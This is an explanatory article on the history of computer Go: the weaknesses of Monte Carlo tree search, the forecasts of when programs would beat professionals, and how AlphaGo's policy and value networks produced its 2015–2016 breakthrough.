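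On the full board, the programs were still losing to strong amateurs. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6-dan amateur, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in a best-of-five match in 2014 and beat Zen by the same score in 2015. These are only eight games, and if the players had been equally strong, Dickhut would still have won both matches by at least that margin about one time in ten. Also in 2015, Zen won two of its three even games against Wen-Chih Chen, a 6-dan amateur, but lost both to Rita Pocsai, a 5-dan. These results fit Zen's KGS rank of 5 or 6 dan.

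The programs were closer in strength to the weakest professionals than to the champions. Fan Hui, the 2-dan professional whom AlphaGo beat in October 2015, had a European rating 212 points above Dickhut's, a gap of about two amateur ranks at 100 points per rank. A program slightly weaker than Dickhut would have needed to improve by roughly two or three ranks to match Fan, or about three years' progress at the pace of 2009 to 2013.

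### Problems that more playouts did not solve

Couëtoux and colleagues described several kinds of position in which extra computing power hardly helped. One is the capturing race, in which each player tries to fill the liberties of the other's group first. A human player counts the liberties. If both groups have eight, whoever moves first wins, so the move is urgent. If the player to move has eight and the opponent has six, the race is already decided and another move there is a waste. The order in which a player fills eight liberties does not matter, but the search treats each of the 40,320 possible orders as a separate line of play. No program using Monte Carlo tree search could reliably distinguish the urgent race from the decided one.

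The programs also had trouble with ko fights. In a ko, the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever, so the rules make a player move elsewhere before recapturing. A good move elsewhere is a threat that the opponent has to answer, and strong players save such threats until they need them. The programs tended to use theirs up early, partly because averaging still made the search overrate threats with only one good answer. In November 2009 the whole audience expected Zen to beat Aoba with six stones, but it lost the game by losing a ko near the end.

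RAVE could also make a program miss the right move. Couëtoux and colleagues give a position in which Fuego missed the only winning move because many of the playouts played it later, when it was a blunder.

Programmers could write rules for some of these cases into the playouts, and Zen's playouts contained more and more such Go knowledge. But each rule took time to write and test, and slowed the playouts down. Couëtoux and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck was still getting human knowledge of Go into the computer, as it had been for the traditional programs.

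## Did experts expect another decade, and why did AlphaGo come sooner?

Some experts expected another decade, but there is little evidence that most did. In *AlphaGo* (2016), the Google blog post announcing the win over Fan Hui, David Silver and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wrote that experts had predicted at least ten more years before a program beat an elite professional. Hassabis told journalists that many researchers had expected to wait another five or ten years for a win over a top player, according to Science News' *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go*. Nobody seems to have polled the experts rigorously, so these claims rest on scattered remarks.

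The remarks also concern different events. Fan was the European champion and a 2-dan professional, but the best players in East Asia were much stronger, so a program could beat a professional well before it could beat the world's best.

### The forecasts

Opinions already differed widely in 1997. Two months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go (quoted by Wei in *Notch one more for computers*). That August, players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, gave a computer about a 60 per cent chance of becoming Go champion before 2020 (Finney, 1997, in the mailing-list message *Re: Computers and games*).

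The most detailed forecast came from Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's creators. In *Cracking Go* (2007), an article for IEEE Spectrum, Hsu wrote that engineers could build a machine of world-champion strength within ten years. He meant to use brute force, as in chess.

Hsu began with the size of the search tree. With 200 possible moves per turn, looking 12 moves ahead means examining about 4×10²⁷ positions. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the effective number of choices per turn to its square root. Null-move pruning reduces it further. The program skips a player's turn, and if a shallow search shows that player still in a good position, it stops exploring that line. Hsu estimated that the two methods together would reduce the effective number of choices per turn to the fourth root of 200, leaving about 200³, or 8 million, positions to examine.

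Judging which groups were alive in each final position would require examining another 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions. Hsu therefore wanted a machine a million times faster than Deep Blue. He expected a factor of 100 from a better chip, another 100 from running 480 of these chips together, and another 100 from ten years of improvement in chip technology.

The weak step was the computation needed to judge the groups. A typical game may have more than ten groups in doubt at once, and the fate of one can affect the others. Hsu calculated that this could raise the number of positions to search from a million to a million to the tenth power. He hoped that reusing earlier results would keep the number close to that for a single group, but claimed only that this was "conceivable".

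Rémi Coulom gave the best-known ten-year forecast shortly after his program Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda, a 9-dan professional, with a four-stone handicap. Alan Levinovitz (2014), in Wired's *The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can't Win*, asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom answered "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions. He gave no calculation, and the question did not specify an opponent, though both men probably meant a top professional like Yoda. Levinovitz also quoted Hsu's view that Monte Carlo methods would play no significant role in beating the best humans.

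In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) noted that progress had slowed, but believed that Monte Carlo programs with a little added knowledge would "eventually" match the best humans. They gave no date. According to a note to the online version, IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, Schaeffer now found it plausible that this would happen soon. Ten years earlier, he had not expected to live to see it.

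Others were more optimistic. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman play in four years. In January 2015 Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, predicted superhuman Go within five years. Around the same time, specialists at a game-AI meeting generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another large organisation could speed up progress.

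### A bet on 1 dan

In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan. John Tromp, then a 1-kyu amateur, thought the answers were too optimistic and bet Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011.

According to computer-go.info, they later shortened the match to seven games and agreed that a hardware limit of about $5,000 was reasonable. In December 2010 Tromp, by then 2 dan, beat Many Faces of Go 4–0 and won the bet.

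Many Faces of Go was probably not the strongest program at the time. Zen had reached 3 dan on KGS in 2009, but its author did not enter it. Tromp lost 3–1 to Zen in January 2012. The bet therefore showed that the program Cook could get was too weak, but did not settle whether the best program would have won in 2010.

### How the forecasts turned out

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) considers AI to have reached the top human level in May 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. The table uses both dates for forecasts about the world's best players.

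| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | Beating humans | 2097 or later | 2016–17 |
| Foresight Exchange | 1997 | Becoming Go champion | 60% before 2020 | 2016–17 |
| Tromp | 1997 | Beating Tromp in a match | 2011 or later | 2012 |
| Hsu | 2007 | World-champion strength | By 2017 | 2016–17 |
| Yamashita | 2011 | Superhuman play | 2015 | 2016–17 |
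| Coulom | 2014 | Winning without a handicap | About 2024 | 2015–16 |
| Bowling | 2015 | Superhuman play | By 2020 | 2016–17 |

Coulom's forecast was off by eight or nine years, whichever opponent he meant. It is the only forecast from the years just before AlphaGo that comes close to "at least another ten years".

Hsu was right about the date but wrong about the method, because AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search and examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue. Yamashita's prediction was nearly right, although the trend he based it on did not continue steadily. Programs stalled after about 2012, then caught up with the trend in one jump. Someone extrapolating the same way in 2014 would have predicted a later date and been further off.

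### Networks that predict expert moves

Two groups published the crucial advance in December 2014, a few months after Coulom and Schaeffer gave their views. Both trained convolutional neural networks, which apply the same learned filters at every point on the board. The network receives a position from a game between strong players and gives a probability for each possible next move, and training adjusts the filters to raise the probability of the move the player chose. Such a network is called a policy network.

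Coulom's pattern ratings predicted 34.9 per cent of moves in 2007. The network in Clark and Storkey's *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) predicted 41.1 per cent on one collection of games and 44.4 per cent on another. It consistently beat GNU Go and won some games against Fuego by playing the move it gave the highest probability, without looking ahead.

In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) used a 12-layer network that predicted expert moves with 55 per cent accuracy, about the same as a 6-dan human. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the network beat GNU Go in 97 per cent of games without any search and matched a Monte Carlo program that simulated a million positions per move. It won only 11 per cent of games against Pachi, a stronger free program, when Pachi had 100,000 playouts per move.

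Programmers no longer had to write down Go knowledge by hand, because these networks could learn it from game records. The networks also complemented tree search. A network can recognise a good shape at once but may miss a simple capture that a search is likely to find.

Other programmers soon took up the idea. A new program called nlp came third at a Japanese tournament on 3 and 4 October 2015 by always playing its network's first choice (computer-go.info, *2015 CGF Open*, 2015). At Facebook, Tian and Zhu trained their program Darkforest to predict the next three moves instead of one (*Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, 2015). It reached 3 dan on KGS without search. A version with tree search won all 250 of its games against Pachi, using half as many playouts. By January 2016, after a few months' work by two people, it had reached 5 dan, which was about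 Zen's level.

### What AlphaGo kept and what it added

Three members of Maddison's group later built AlphaGo with a larger team at DeepMind. Two of them knew Monte Carlo Go well, as Silver had worked on RAVE and Aja Huang had written a strong program called Erica. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described AlphaGo in the Nature paper *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*.

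AlphaGo kept the basic search cycle of selecting, expanding, playing out and backing up. It backed up averages, as UCT did, and after searching it played the move with the most visits. The neural networks changed how it selected moves and evaluated the positions it reached.

At each position in the tree, AlphaGo selects the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√T / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and T is the total number of tries for all moves in that position. The constant c sets the size of the bonus. After 100 visits to a position, an untried move with a probability of 40 per cent has a bonus of 4c. One with a probability of 0.1 per cent has a bonus of 0.01c, so the search will probably not try it unless the other moves turn out badly, whereas plain UCT would have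 tried both moves at least once.

When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. It runs one playout, as earlier programs did, and it uses a value network to estimate directly from the position who will win. AlphaGo then backs up the average of the two results. The value network is the kind of evaluation function that programmers had failed to write by hand.

DeepMind trained the networks in three stages:

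1. A 13-layer policy network learned from about 30 million positions in 160,000 KGS games between strong players. It predicted 57 per cent of moves.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.
3. The improved copy then played 30 million games against itself. The value network learned to predict the winner from a single position in each game.

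The third stage solved a problem with training on human games. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share the same winner, so a value network trained on whole games memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Training on one position per game gave errors of 0.226 and 0.234, respectively.

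The search used the first policy network rather than the improved copy. The copy played better on its own, but it concentrated on a single best move, while the original, trained on human games, gave weight to several good ones. AlphaGo's playouts used much simpler patterns, which predicted only 24 per cent of moves but ran about 1,500 times faster than the policy network. AlphaGo did not use RAVE, which gave no benefit once the policy network was in place.

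The team measured what each part contributed by removing it. The table gives Elo ratings on a single machine, with Crazy Stone for comparison.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without playouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with playouts alone | 1,457 |

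AlphaGo's advantage over earlier programs came from adding neural networks to the search. With playouts alone, it was much weaker than Crazy Stone. The policy network raised its rating by 959 points, and the value network added another 474. Playouts still mattered, since removing them lowered the rating by more than 700 points.

### The matches of 2015

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 even games against Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GNU Go. It played these games on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks quickly. When it gave its opponents a four-stone handicap, it still won 77 per cent of its games against Crazy Stone, 86 per cent against Zen and 99 per cent against Pachi. Crazy Stone and Zen won about half their games against professionals when they received the same handicap.

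Fan played AlphaGo in London from 5 to 9 October 2015 and lost all five formal games. They also played five informal games with less time per move, and Fan won two. If the players had been equally strong, AlphaGo would have had about a 1 in 18 chance of winning at least eight of the ten games. It was probably the stronger player, but ten games are too few to measure by how much.

For this match AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. (The table on computer-go.info lists 48 GPUs, possibly through confusion with the 48 CPUs of the single-machine version.)

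The result surprised experts. David Fotland, who wrote Many Faces of Go, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. Fotland and Schaeffer still expected Lee to win in March. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was more cautious, telling Conn (2016) in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* that the world champion was considerably stronger than Fan, but that he could not confidently predict humans would stay ahead much longer.

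### A break in the trend, or a bigger effort?

Silver and colleagues equate about 230 Elo points with one KGS rank. On that scale, the AlphaGo version that played Fan was a little over five ranks stronger than Crazy Stone, or about five years ahead at the earlier pace of one dan a year. But Araki (2017) says in *Two Information-Engineering Approaches to Go*, a doctoral thesis in Japanese, that the older programs had hardly improved between about 2012 and 2015.

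A sceptic could attribute much of the jump to resources. DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people, while one or two programmers had written most of the earlier programs, and AlphaGo used far more computing power than any of those programs. On this view, the forecasters who expected another ten years were wrong mainly because they assumed that small groups would keep doing the work.

The hardware used during play explains only part of the gain. On a single machine, AlphaGo was already four ranks above Crazy Stone. Moving to the cluster that played Fan added 250 rating points, about one rank, and a larger cluster with 280 GPUs added only 28 more. AlphaGo did need GPUs, however. With only one, its rating fell to 2,181, about one rank above Crazy Stone, but a second raised it to 2,738. The policy and value networks probably competed for time on a single GPU.

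Resources mattered more for developing AlphaGo than for playing the match. A lone programmer could have run the program but would have struggled to develop it. Training the final networks took about four weeks on 50 GPUs, and would have taken about four years on one. Those figures exclude the designs the team tried and rejected.

The new method therefore explains most of the break, and DeepMind's resources explain why it came within a year of the first strong networks. Forecasters could have predicted part of this from December 2014, when a network without search matched a Monte Carlo program. Bowling gave his estimate of five years at most a month later.

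Small teams also advanced quickly once they adopted neural networks. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range on KGS in January 2016, reportedly because it had added neural networks. By the end of that year Zen was playing professionals without a handicap on one machine with four GPUs, though by then AlphaGo's methods had been published. Cho Chikun, who had lost to DolBaram in March 2015 after giving it four stones, played three even games against Zen and won 2–1.
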